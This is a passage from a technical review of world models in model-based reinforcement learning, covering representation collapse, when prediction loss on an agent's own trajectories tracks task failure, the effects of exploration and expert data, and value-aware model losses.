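In all these experiments, the model stays fixed during the search, and so does its loss on any given dataset. The loss therefore can't show how much the planner will exploit the model's errors. By the exploitability theorem described earlier, nearly every imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, and searching for the best predicted outcome is an effective way to find such pairs. Imagination training is also a search, because it adjusts the policy to maximize predicted return.

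### Representation collapse

The most extreme failure is the collapse described in the first section, in which a model gets a loss near zero by making all its latents nearly the same. All actions then appear to lead to nearly the same latent state, so the planner cannot rank them.

Min and colleagues produced this collapse by training LeWorldModel without the term that Maes and colleagues added to prevent it. The squared error five model steps ahead fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about $2\times10^{-6}$ on every task. Success fell as well:

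| Task | Success, normal model | Success, collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single run of 50 episodes, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but the PushT result is clear.

Partial collapse is harder to notice because a model's latents can be well spread out overall and still be nearly identical for two states that a planner needs to tell apart. *PhyLatent* (2026) describes a case in which the latents ranked two candidates in the wrong order, so the planner chose one that ended 10 cm from the goal over one that would have ended 1.5 cm away. On Cube, the standard model failed to distinguish physically different states in 45.5% of the paper's tests. Additional training objectives lowered this to 32.8% and also reduced two other kinds of local collapse. Average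 success over four tasks rose from 79.9% to 86.5%. However, the new objectives used measurements of the physical state, and this extra information may have helped in other ways too.

A bad model can score well on a consistency check, just as it can have a low loss. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a model's predictions diverge when its input images are blurred or otherwise disturbed. A collapsed model gets a perfect score because all its predictions are the same. The paper therefore also applies the same actions to pairs of different states and counts how often the predicted trajectories stay farther apart than the disturbance alone would push them. A fully collapsed model fails this second test on every pair.

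## What does a high loss on the agent's own trajectories show?

Researchers can measure the loss along the agent's own trajectories to catch model errors in states that only the current policy visits. Chen and colleagues did this with DreamerV3 on 31 tasks, comparing agents that collected their own experience with agents that learned from the same experience without collecting it.

Eighteen of the tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. They cover nine problems, each with one version that takes coordinates or joint readings as input and one that takes images. Another eight are Metaworld tasks, and the last five are simplified Atari games from MinAtar. Each agent trained for one million environment steps, with three random seeds per task. The scores and losses come from the regular test episodes described in the first section. The score covers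 the whole episode, but the loss covers at most 500 steps of it.

### Active, Passive and Tandem agents

The Active agent is ordinary DreamerV3, which collects its own data as it learns.

The Passive agent starts with the full buffer that an Active agent has built by the end of training, so it has successful episodes to learn from right away. It samples from this buffer at random and never adds to it.

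The Tandem agent trains on the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order. The two initially differ only in the random weights of their networks. Both offline agents, Passive and Tandem, also run test episodes but don't learn from them.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) introduced the tandem design in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they used it on agents without a world model. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement producing it learned to see properly.

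In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the offline agents usually scored lower than the Active agent and had a much higher loss on their test episodes. The Tandem agents did worst. Passive agents sometimes learned faster at first, as on Pick-Place, a robot-arm task, but their scores then varied more or fell. Space Invaders was one of the exceptions, with Passive agents solving the task sooner than Active ones. The evidence is learning curves for each task, which show the direction of the relationship between loss and score better than its strength.

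The gap may arise because an agent's policy determines which states its world model has to handle, so small differences between agents can grow. Image classifiers don't choose their test pictures, and two that learn from the same pictures with different initial weights usually end up about equally good. When Chen and colleagues gave a Tandem agent almost the same initial weights as the Active agent, the two still ended up performing very differently, although they tried this with only one seed.

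### The maze

In the maze from the first section, only the Active agent reaches the goal. Chen and colleagues measured how familiar each agent's path was by counting how often each cell along it appeared in the training data. The median count was 650 for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent. The loss stays low along the Active agent's whole path and is high where the offline agents get stuck.

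At least half of the points on the Tandem agent's path lie in cells with 37 or more visits, so the path runs through familiar areas as well as unfamiliar ones. The agent returns to familiar states after failing, but then fails again.

Chen and colleagues explain this with a cycle that starts during training:

1. The world model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, and the policy learns in imagination to go there.
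2. An Active agent then goes there in reality, stores what happens and corrects its model. An offline agent can't, so its policy keeps learning from the error.
3. In a test episode, the faulty policy leads the agent to a novel state, where the model's predictions are poor and the loss rises.
4. The policy chooses its actions from the model's latent state, which can also be wrong in a novel state. It therefore picks a worse action, which leads to more novel states.

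The cycle ends when the episode does, or when the agent happens to return to a familiar state. The latent state can become badly wrong. At step 84 of one test episode of the Passive agent, the image reconstructed from the latent state shows the ball (the point in the maze) near the goal, but the ball is actually far away, in a part of the maze largely unfamiliar to the model.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives a small example of how the first step can happen. In its environment, one region gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives only negative rewards. The policy that collects the data almost never takes the action leading to the bad region, so errors about that region barely affect the loss. The model can then predict a reward of 20 there, and the best policy according to the model takes that action every time. Along the new policy's path, the loss is high because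 the reward prediction is off by more than 20.

The critic's estimates offer some support for this explanation. On seven tasks, Chen and colleagues compared the return that the critic predicted with the discounted rewards the agent then collected. The offline agents' critics predicted high returns for trajectories that earned little reward, and their errors stayed well above the Active agent's throughout training. The measurement is rough, since each true value comes from a single trajectory. On Pick-Place, even the Active agent's error was larger than the return itself. On a task where a four-legged robot must run, the Passive agent did well despite overestimating its return.

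### Expert data

If offline agents fail because they visit states missing from their data, training them only on good episodes should make them perform worse. Chen and colleagues tested this by training three Passive agents, each on half of the Active agent's buffer. One got the second half, which the researchers treat as expert data because the Active agent had mostly learned the task by then. Another got the first half, and the third got a random sample from the whole buffer.

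The agent with expert data did worst, and its loss on its own test episodes was high and kept growing. Expert episodes mostly repeat a few ways of solving the task, so after a small mistake the agent soon reaches a state the data doesn't contain. The mixed sample generally worked better than the first half alone, so good episodes help when the data also covers other states.

The maze was an exception. Late in training, the agent with the mixed sample scored lower than the one with only early data, and its loss was slightly higher. The Active agent had already learned to solve the maze by the halfway point, so the second half of the buffer added mostly repetition. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mixed sample covered less of the maze. Their "expert" data comes from one agent's own training, so the result may not carry over to demonstrations by many people.

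Studies of robot world models give mixed evidence on this question. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) fine-tuned existing models on successful demonstrations from a physical robot arm. When the models then predicted the outcomes of actions that had actually failed, 90% of the predictions looked like successes, judged by distance in latent space. In a separate evaluation, the figure was 33% for models whose training data also included failures. The researchers produced these failures by altering the actions in successful demonstrations and carrying out the altered actions.

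The kind of failure also mattered. With the same number of failures per task, adding failures from altered demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the values the model gave to successes and failures, while adding failures from the robot's own policy produced a gap of only 0.014. This counts slightly against the idea that an agent's own mistakes are the best data for correcting its model, although the gap measures how well the model separates success from failure, not task performance.

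*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) measured task performance on PushT. Adding 8,000 failed trajectories to the world model's data raised the average success rate of policies trained in imagination from 17.3% to 18.5%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs of about two points. The success rate of a policy trained only to imitate the data fell from 15.1% to 13.6%, because it copied the failures.

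By contrast, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) fine-tuned a video model only on successful demonstrations and found that it could still generate realistic failures, such as a robot arm stopping short of its target. The paper supports this with example videos but doesn't report how often the model predicts failures correctly. The model may also have learned about failures before fine-tuning.

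### Cause or symptom?

The cycle involves both a faulty model and a faulty policy, and a high loss on the agent's trajectories doesn't distinguish between them. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave a Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step, so that only the policy differed. With joint readings as input, the Tandem agent nearly matched the Active agent on Hopper Hop, where a one-legged robot has to hop, but it remained far behind with the four-legged robot.

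A worse world model than the Active agent's therefore explains much of the failure on some tasks but not on others. When two agents share a model, any difference in loss between their test episodes must come from the states their policies lead them to.

Still, the experiment doesn't rule out model error as a cause. The Active agent's data corrects the model mainly around that agent's own path, so a model that is accurate for its policy can be misleading for another. This may be why Passive agents didn't benefit from a frozen copy of the Active agent's final model. The frozen model had learned from the whole buffer, but nothing corrected it when a new policy began to exploit its remaining errors.

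In a second example from Delgrange and colleagues, a model that suits one policy fails another. An encoder gives the same latent to two states, one that the agent reaches 90% of the time and one that it reaches 10% of the time. A certain action earns 2 in the first state and −20 in the second. The agent's original policy almost never takes this action, so under that policy the two states are worth about the same and merging them does no harm. Suppose the agent then tries the action a few times, gets the reward of 2, and starts always taking it. It can't tell the two states apart, so its average reward is $0.9\times2-0.1\times20=-0.2$.

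In the maze, the policy goes wrong before the loss rises. Just before the offline agents enter unfamiliar areas, the loss is still low, but the ball is already moving away from the usual route. The loss becomes high because of where the policy then takes the ball. Chen and colleagues found this order harder to see in the half-cheetah, where a slightly wrong gait is less obvious than a ball rolling the wrong way.

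Model errors during training may have caused the bad policy, but they occurred on imagined trajectories, so the loss on a real test episode doesn't measure them. A rise in that loss can therefore come after the most important mistake. Once the agent is in a novel state, a wrong latent state can cause further bad actions, and the high loss is then a sign of this problem.

Offline agents can also fail without a world model. Ostrovski and colleagues used a method that learns the value of each action directly. On each of 57 Atari games, they trained an active agent and a tandem partner that learned from the active agent's data. The partner generally did much worse, and after 100 million steps its preferred action differed from the active agent's in more than 75% of states on average. The performance gap shrank only slightly when the partner learned from the active agent's value targets. The researchers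 mainly attribute the gap to the value network generalising badly to actions that are rare in the data.

An even stronger test removes model error altogether. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) took methods that train a policy on fixed data plus short rollouts in a learned model, and replaced the learned model with the true dynamics. The scores below are normalised so that an expert scores about 100. The dataset names describe the skill of the policies that produced them.

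| Task and dataset | Learned model | True dynamics | True dynamics, cautious values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

With a perfect model, performance collapsed on most of the datasets. Sims and colleagues trace this to the short rollouts. Some states are so far from the data that the agent can reach them only on the last step of a rollout. The agent uses the estimated values of these states to update the values of earlier ones, but it never tries an action from them, so it never corrects the estimates. If an estimate is too high, the policy heads for that state, and the error spreads. In a simple two-dimensional environment, correcting the values of just 0.4% of the states prevented the collapse. A more practical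 remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to train several value networks and use the lowest estimate.

Replacing the learned model with a perfect one also removes the penalty that these methods normally give the policy for going where the model is uncertain. That penalty had apparently been keeping the agents away from states with bad value estimates. Even so, the agents fail without any prediction error, so a high loss isn't necessary for failure. DreamerV3 also trains its critic on short rollouts from stored states, so a similar problem could contribute to the overestimates that Chen and colleagues found, although they didn't test this.

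When an offline agent is failing, a high loss on its own trajectories is good evidence that the agent has reached states its model predicts poorly, but it doesn't show that a better model would have prevented the failure.

### High loss without failure

Chen and colleagues call the loss a "pessimistic indicator" of degraded performance because it can be high when the agent is doing well. One reason is irreducible noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) adds another, the errors that remain because the network's size and training are limited. Both raise the loss even in familiar states.

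The model may also be wrong about details that the task doesn't require, as with the distracting variables in *Not All Errors Matter*. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, by Domberg and Schildbach (2025), shows how much the error can vary during normal, successful behaviour. They had a trained DreamerV3 agent forecast the next 16 steps at every moment and compared the forecasts with what happened. In one task, a robot arm picks up a ball and holds it at a target. The error peaked at about 1.5 during the pickup and fell to about 0.4 once the ball was in place. They then simulated a fault that made the elbow turn three times as far as before. The arm began to shake the ball, but the error rose only to about 1.0, below its peak during the successful pickup.

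The environment sometimes limits how much prediction errors hurt performance. In a narrow corridor of the maze, the walls keep the point on course even if the model predicts its position badly. Ostrovski and colleagues give a real example, Pong, which has only three actions. In many states none of them has a lasting effect, so a policy can play well despite large errors in its value estimates. A policy may also choose the right action by luck when the model has misrepresented the state.

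You can't tell from a spike in prediction error alone whether an agent has recovered or failed, because a good policy can recover from an event that its model couldn't have predicted. Domberg and Schildbach trained an agent to fly a small quadcopter around a square and then hit the real quadcopter with a broomstick. The prediction error spiked, then returned to its previous level after the quadcopter regained its balance. In a simulation of the same experiment, the error rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5 and fell back. When they increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking figure, it kept falling over, and the error rose with each fall.

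A model can also make large errors without making a planner's choices much worse. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for PushT starting positions where LeWorldModel predicts especially badly. They then compared a planner that uses the model to rank action sequences with one that uses the simulator. They measured progress as the share of the block's initial distance to the goal that the planner removes, which is negative if the block ends up farther away.

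| Starting positions | Progress with the model | Progress with the simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction error | −0.100 | 0.344 | 0.443 |
| Medium | 0.061 | 0.532 | 0.471 |
| Random | 0.045 | 0.373 | 0.328 |

The planner that used the model did worst from the starting positions with the highest prediction error. But the planner with perfect predictions also did worst there, so these positions are probably harder whichever predictions the planner uses. Using the model instead of perfect predictions lowered performance about as much from the medium-error positions as from the highest-error ones. Each group contains only four starting positions, which is too few to rank the groups but enough to raise doubt that prediction error is a good measure of how much the errors reduce performance.

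### Failure with a low loss

Chen and colleagues also found agents that failed despite a low loss, so the loss can miss failures as well as raise false alarms, which the word "pessimistic" doesn't convey. Some of these agents were trained on exploration data, which the next section covers. Others were trained on ordinary task data in the MinAtar game Freeway, where the player has to cross a road full of fast cars. One group of Passive agents in that game scored well below the Active agents but had a low loss on their test episodes.

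Chen and colleagues suggest that the rules of the game explain this. In the maze, an agent that gets lost stays lost, and every step in a novel state raises the average loss. In Freeway, an agent that makes a mistake soon gets hit by a car and goes back to the start, where the model predicts well.

If the loss were 1 in familiar states and 10 in novel ones, an agent that spent 300 of 500 steps lost in the maze would have an average loss of 6.4. An agent that got hit once every 50 steps, after three novel steps each time, would average 1.54, even if it never crossed the road. Chen and colleagues didn't test their explanation, which they could have done by checking the loss just before each collision. Their averaging may also contribute to the result, because a MinAtar episode can last 2,500 steps and the average covers at most 500 of them.

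## How can exploration data lower the loss without improving the task?

A world model can have a low loss while the agent fails at its task, even without resets like those in Freeway, if the model has learned to predict the places where the agent fails. Exploration data, which an agent collects to learn about its environment rather than to earn task reward, can produce such a model.

### Exploring by disagreement

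Chen and colleagues collected their exploration data with Plan2Explore, a method from *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020). During exploration, the agent ignores the task reward and earns an exploration reward for going where its predictions are uncertain:

1. The agent collects a few episodes with random actions and trains a world model on them.
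2. It also trains five small networks, each of which takes a latent state and an action and predicts the encoder's output for the next image. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, so their predictions differ in situations that the data doesn't cover.
3. An exploration policy trains in imagination, with the disagreement between the five networks as its reward.
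4. The agent runs this policy in the real environment, adds the new episodes to its buffer, and returns to training the models.

The disagreement is the variance of the predictions. For a single predicted number and $K$ networks with predictions $\mu_k$ and average $\bar\mu$, it is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

Suppose the number records whether the maze's fair gate is open (1) or shut (0). Early on, the five networks might predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a disagreement of 0.1. With more data, they all approach the true average of 0.5. Once they predict 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the disagreement is 0.00025, and the agent has almost no reason to keep watching the gate. But the expected squared prediction error never falls below 0.25, so an agent rewarded for prediction error could stay at the gate forever.

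Sekar and colleagues derive this reward from information gain, the amount that the next observation $h$ is expected to reveal about the unknown parameters $w$ of the dynamics:

$$I(h;w\mid s,a)=H(h\mid s,a)-H(h\mid w,s,a).$$

The entropy $H(h\mid s,a)$ is the total uncertainty about what happens next, and $H(h\mid w,s,a)$ is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the dynamics. Sekar and colleagues give every network's prediction the same fixed spread, which makes the noise term constant, so the information gain is largest where the networks' predictions are farthest apart. The variance of the predictions is a convenient measure of that distance. Low disagreement doesn't prove that the predictions are right, because five similar networks trained on the same data can share a mistake.

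Exploring in imagination also lets the agent plan a route to a place it has never visited. An agent that can measure novelty only after visiting a place has to reach it by chance first. When Sekar and colleagues limited the agent to planning one step ahead, it did worse.

After exploring, the agent receives the task's reward function. It uses this function to label its stored experience, trains a reward predictor, and trains a task policy in imagination, without further interaction with the environment. Sekar and colleagues tested this on 20 image-based control tasks. The agent's performance came close to that of Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3 that received the task reward throughout.

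The broader data mattered most when the task changed. Dreamer learned to make the half-cheetah run forward, but it did about as badly as random exploration at running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward when it used the data from running forward. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks.

### Offline agents with exploration data

Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison of Active, Passive and Tandem agents, but had the Active agent collect its data with Plan2Explore's exploration policy. The Active agent also trained a task policy, which it used only in test episodes. The offline agents trained their own task policies on the same data.

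Exploration data generally helped the offline agents. The Passive agents mostly scored higher than the exploring Active agent, and on some tasks they matched an Active agent that had pursued the task reward all along. The Tandem agents mostly did about as well as the exploring Active agent.

However, the exploring agent is easier to outperform than the ordinary one because its task policy doesn't choose which data to collect, so, like the Passive agents, it can't directly correct its own mistakes. Some of the Passive agents' advantage may also come from having the complete buffer from the start.

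On harder tasks, such as Quadruped Run from images (where a four-legged robot must run) and Pick-Place from joint readings, agents trained only on exploration data scored far below the ordinary Active agent. Chen and colleagues point out that much of this data is irrelevant to the task and interferes with learning a good task policy. For example, a robot that explores many leg movements may seldom run.

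They therefore also tried a mixture of the two rewards,

$$r=w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}\,D,\qquad w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}=1.$$

In the maze, an agent with only the task reward keeps to a few routes toward the goal, while an agent with only the exploration reward spreads its visits over the whole maze. The mixture also covers the maze broadly but concentrates more near the goal.

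On Quadruped Run, an exploration weight of 0.5 worked best, improving on the task reward alone, especially for Passive agents. The best weight was 0.9 for Pick-Place and the maze with images. These weights don't give the share of reward that comes from exploration, because the two rewards have different scales and the disagreement shrinks as the models learn. Chen and colleagues compared weights on only these three tasks, which is too few to give a general rule for choosing one.

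*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) also estimates model error from ensemble disagreement, but it trains the agent's exploration skills to gather information about the factors that matter for the tasks.

### A low loss on a failed episode

With exploration data, the agents that did worse still usually had a higher loss on their test episodes, but Chen and colleagues report two exceptions in which an agent had a low loss and still scored lower than the exploring Active agent. One is the Tandem agent on Finger Turn Hard from images, where a robot finger must turn a hinged object to a target. The other is the Passive agent on Reacher Hard from state readings, where a two-jointed arm must reach a small target.

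Chen and colleagues explain this by the breadth of the data. A high loss on a failed episode comes largely from novel states, and exploration leaves fewer states novel. An arm that swings around without finding the target fails the task, but an explorer has probably moved the arm through the same positions many times. Both tasks also give a reward only at the target, so the data may contain too few rewarded steps to train a good policy, even if it has plenty of examples of how the arm moves.

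A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Model A learned from task data and has an error of 0.1 on the task path, the set of states that successful episodes pass through, and 1.0 everywhere else. Model B learned from exploration data and has an error of 0.2 everywhere. A's agent spends 60% of its steps on the path and succeeds in 60% of its episodes. B's agent spends 20% of its steps there and succeeds in 20%. We can score both models on three sets of episodes:

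| Test episodes | Steps on the task path | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A's agent | 60% | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| From B's agent | 20% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A fixed set of successful episodes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

A has a loss of $0.6\times0.1+0.4\times1.0=0.46$ on its own agent's episodes, and B has a loss of 0.20 on its own agent's episodes. B's loss is less than half of A's, even though B's agent fails four times out of five and A's usually succeeds. On the fixed set of successful episodes, A's loss is half of B's.

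If a share $p$ of the test steps lies on the path, the losses are

$$L_A=0.1\,p+1.0\,(1-p)=1-0.9\,p,\qquad L_B=0.2 .$$

A's loss is lower than B's only if $p$ is above 8/9, meaning that A's agent spends more than about 89% of its steps on the path.

By the same formulas, if A's agent goes from 60% to 80% of its steps on the path, A's loss falls from 0.46 to 0.28. B's loss stays at 0.2 whether its agent always succeeds or always fails. A high loss on A's own episodes is a sign that its agent is leaving the path because A is much less accurate off the path, so making the model accurate there also removes that sign.

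B does predict its agent's episodes well, and A's loss on them would be four times as high. But the loss measures how well the model predicts where the agent goes, not whether the agent should go there. Most of B's accuracy is on states that a good policy for the current task would avoid. That accuracy would become useful if the goal moved to another part of the maze, as Plan2Explore's broad knowledge did when the half-cheetah had to run backward.

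### Isolating the effect of coverage

Chen and colleagues offer the breadth of the data as an explanation and leave a detailed analysis to future work. A failed episode can also be easy to predict regardless of the training data. If the finger barely moves, almost any model will predict the next image well. Chance is another possible explanation, at least on Finger Turn Hard, where the Tandem agent's score was close to the range of the Active agent's three runs.

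To isolate the effect of coverage, an experiment could test several copies of the world model on the same recorded set of failed episodes. The copies would train on equally large datasets that contain different numbers of transitions from the states in those episodes. As a control, other copies would train on data with the same number of transitions removed at random. The episodes, their scores and their noise would be the same for every model, so if the loss on them rose as their states were removed from the training data, but stayed about the same in the control, coverage would be the reason.

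To check whether this lower loss comes without better performance, one could train a new task policy in each model, with the same reward predictor and starting weights, and compare the policies' task scores. If policies trained in the models with broader coverage scored no higher, the added coverage would have lowered the loss without improving task performance.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) comes close to running the prediction half of this experiment. For each of two robot tasks, it trains the same latent dynamics model on two datasets. Both contain the same 200 expert demonstrations, and each adds 1,000 episodes collected by a robot policy, including failures. One dataset uses an early version of the policy, which covers more of the environment, and the other uses the final version. The image encoder is frozen, so differences in the learned latents can't affect the comparison.

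On the same held-out episodes, the model trained on the broader data had a lower error at all three prediction steps on both tasks. But those episodes came from policy checkpoints across the whole of training, so they probably resembled the broader dataset more than the narrower one. The comparison also doesn't test whether the more accurate model leads to better actions.

*Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) also finds that greater dataset coverage of the latent space correlates with lower error in several models. The correlation is strongest for PlaNet, the latent world model that Plan2Explore's model is based on.

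### Scoring every model on the same data

In the two-model example, testing both models on the same data removes the confusion caused by agents going to different places. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) used a shared test set to compare five world-model designs on seven image-based control tasks. Some designs predict images as well as rewards, and one predicts only rewards. All of them use the same cross-entropy planner, so no learned policy complicates the comparison.

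Each design collected its own data while learning. Babaeizadeh and colleagues then pooled the data from all five designs, retrained each one on the pool, and measured the error in predicted reward on held-out data from the pool. Lower error went with a higher score on five of the seven tasks. The correlation between error and score was −0.98 on the half-cheetah and between −0.47 and −0.62 on four other tasks. It was +0.58 on catching a ball in a cup and +0.86 on balancing a pole.

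The ball-in-cup result means little, because every design scored above 900 out of 1,000. With only five designs per task, even a correlation of 0.87 is not significant at the usual 5% level, so only the half-cheetah correlation stands out. It comes from the gap between two groups of designs. Two had errors above 0.20 and scored below 300, while the other three had errors below 0.08 and scored about 500. Of those three, one had nearly twice the error of another but the same score. Error on a shared test set separates bad models from good ones here, but it doesn't help to choose among the good ones.

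The designs also ranked differently on shared data than when each collected its own. On Walker, a design that had done poorly with its own data scored highest on the pooled data, at 731. Babaeizadeh and colleagues speculate that some errors make a model optimistic about unfamiliar states, which leads the planner to try them and collect better data for later training. With a more accurate model, the planner may keep returning to states where it already expects a good reward.

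### Exploration can also raise the loss

Exploration data tends to lower the loss on later test episodes, but collecting it can raise the loss on the explorer's own buffer. Plan2Explore's policy visits states where its five networks disagree, and the world model usually predicts badly in those states.

Suppose an explorer predicts the left half of the maze with an error of 0.2 and the right half with an error of 1.0. If it spends 80% of its next episode in the right half, the loss on that episode is 0.84. An agent with the same model that stayed in the left half would have a loss of 0.2 and learn much less. After training on the new episode, the explorer's error and the disagreement in the right half both fall, and the policy moves on to another area that the model still predicts poorly.

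The loss on the buffer can therefore stay high while the model improves everywhere. An agent that pursues the task reward, by contrast, fills its buffer with similar episodes that are easy to predict. Comparing the two models by the loss on their own buffers would favor the one that has learned less about the environment. A high buffer loss also lowers the ratio of evaluation loss to buffer loss, a possible warning sign that a later section discusses.

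When the explorer's loss drops, the explorer may have learned the environment or may have stopped finding new places. A fixed test set that covers the environment would distinguish these cases, because the explorer can't change the test data.

### What exploration contributes to later tasks

If exploration produces broad knowledge, it should help most with tasks that the agent doesn't know in advance. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, tested this by letting agents explore without task rewards and then training them further on tasks. For exploration, they used random network distillation (Burda and colleagues), which rewards an agent for reaching observations where it can't yet predict a fixed random network's output. The agent was a version of MuZero, which searches through possible actions using a model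 that predicts rewards, values and the agent's next choices.

The benefit was largest on Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements and a newly generated world for each episode. After a million steps with rewards, agents that had explored first collected an average reward of 12.7, compared with 8.5 for agents that started from scratch. The exploration took 150 million steps, so it reduced the number of steps with rewards that agents needed, but not the total number of steps.

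On RoboDesk, where a robot arm handles a fixed set of objects on a desk, exploration made later learning faster but didn't raise the final success rate. On a Metaworld benchmark, where the later tasks involve objects the agent never encountered while exploring, exploration gave a small advantage for about the first 20 million of 85 million frames. Walker and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the arm alone was not enough to help much with new objects.

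Even on Crafter, the model accounts for only part of the gain, because exploration also taught the agent useful behavior. Performance fell when Walker and colleagues reset the parts of the network that predict the dynamics, and fell further when they also reset the policy that guides the search. They compared returns, not prediction losses, so their results show that exploration can help later tasks but not that the agents with the most accurate models gained the most.

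### Expert data can hide what actions do

Expert data can produce a low loss for a very different reason. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the data never shows what any other action would do. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that a model can then ignore the action altogether. Let $T(s,a)$ be the true next state and $\pi_E(s)$ the expert's action. The model

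$$\hat T(s,a)=T\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big)$$

has zero error on the expert's data, whatever $a$ is. In a corridor of the maze where every recorded push goes right, this model predicts that the point will move right even if the agent pushes left. A planner using the model would think that all pushes are equally good.

The AnyGoal benchmark tests models trained on expert data on new goals in the same environments. The training data contains the states and the actions of the new tasks, but often not in the same combinations. In one variant of TwoRoom, the agent follows a triangular route instead of heading for the door between the rooms. In Avoid-T, a variant of PushT, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block that the expert always pushed.

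Nam and colleagues tested five world models that take images as input. The table gives each model's error on the new task as a multiple of its error on the original one, measured after 25 environment steps for the route and after five for Avoid-T.

| Model | Error on the route | Success, TwoRoom → route | Error on Avoid-T | Success, PushT → Avoid-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.94 | 89% → 81% | 1.42 | 85% → 27% |
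| Sensorimotor World Model | 0.19 | 100% → 100% | 1.59 | 85% → 85% |
| DINO-WM | 0.76 | 100% → 100% | 1.14 | 74% → 11% |
| DriftWorld | 0.01 | 90% → 73% | 0.71 | 43% → 0% |
| IRASim | 0.82 | 76% → 62% | 0.77 | 5% → 0% |

On the route, the error falls for all five models, but success falls for three and stays at 100% for the other two. On Avoid-T, only the model whose error grows the most keeps its success rate, and the two models whose error falls never succeed.

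Differences in task difficulty may explain some of this. A point that moves freely is easier to predict than one pushing a block, so the error can fall on a new task even if the model is no better suited to it. In another variant of PushT, the agent has to place the block across the target shape in the opposite orientation. This task requires contact with the block, and error rose and success fell for all five models. Nam and colleagues suggest that a planner can tolerate bad predictions in free space because many action sequences lead to the goal, whereas there are fewer ways to succeed at a task that requires precise contact.

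They also found signs that models rely on the expert's habits. When they changed the action but kept the state, the predictions changed less in states where the expert nearly always took the same action. The Sensorimotor World Model, which did best on Avoid-T, trains its encoder so that the action can be recovered from two successive latent states. That may have kept it from ignoring actions, although it did worse than LeWorldModel at placing the block across the target.

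The expert data can't fully explain the failures on these two tasks. Nam and colleagues also trained models on the same expert episodes with the true positions in place of images. These models succeeded at least 99% of the time on both the route and Avoid-T, so the data contained enough information about the effects of actions. Much of the trouble must therefore come from how the other models represent images.

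The amount of expert data also matters. In an environment of four connected rooms, *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compares a model trained on 150 expert trajectories with one trained on 300,000 from the same source. The first predicts the expert's usual next move almost regardless of the action it receives, while the second responds nearly perfectly to every action. The larger dataset presumably includes enough unusual choices by the expert to show what other actions do. If the expert always took the same action in a given state, more of its data would not help.

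## Which measurements track performance better than the plain loss?

A better measurement would count only the prediction errors that change what the agent does or how much reward it collects. Researchers have proposed several such measurements, but most require things the plain loss doesn't, such as a trained value function or real trials of several policies.

### Value-aware error

In the simulation identity, a wrong prediction matters only as far as it changes the predicted value of the next state. A value-aware loss measures this effect directly. For a value function $V$, a state $s$ and an action $a$, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, give a loss that amounts to

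$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(\hat s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose a gate in the maze opens with probability 0.7, but the model predicts 0.9. If an open gate is worth 1 and a shut one 0, the squared error in expected value is $(0.9-0.7)^2=0.04$. If a short detour makes a shut gate worth 0.9, the model's expected value is 0.99 and the true one is 0.97, so the squared error drops to 0.0004. The log-likelihood loss is the same in both cases because the probabilities are the same.

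This measure needs a good value function, but it doesn't need a list of relevant variables, as the decision-relevant error in *Not All Errors Matter* does. A value function that gives every state the same value makes the error zero for any model. Early in training, the value function may also give equal values to states whose true values differ, such as those around a goal the agent has never reached.

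*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the original 2017 loss, which takes the largest gap over a set of possible value functions, so a model does well only if it suits all of them. A later version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current value estimate, as in the formula above. It is more practical, but its target changes whenever the estimate does.

A model with zero value-aware error gives the same update to $V$ as the real environment would. The idea of value equivalence extends this to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$. A model is value-equivalent for these sets if, in every state,

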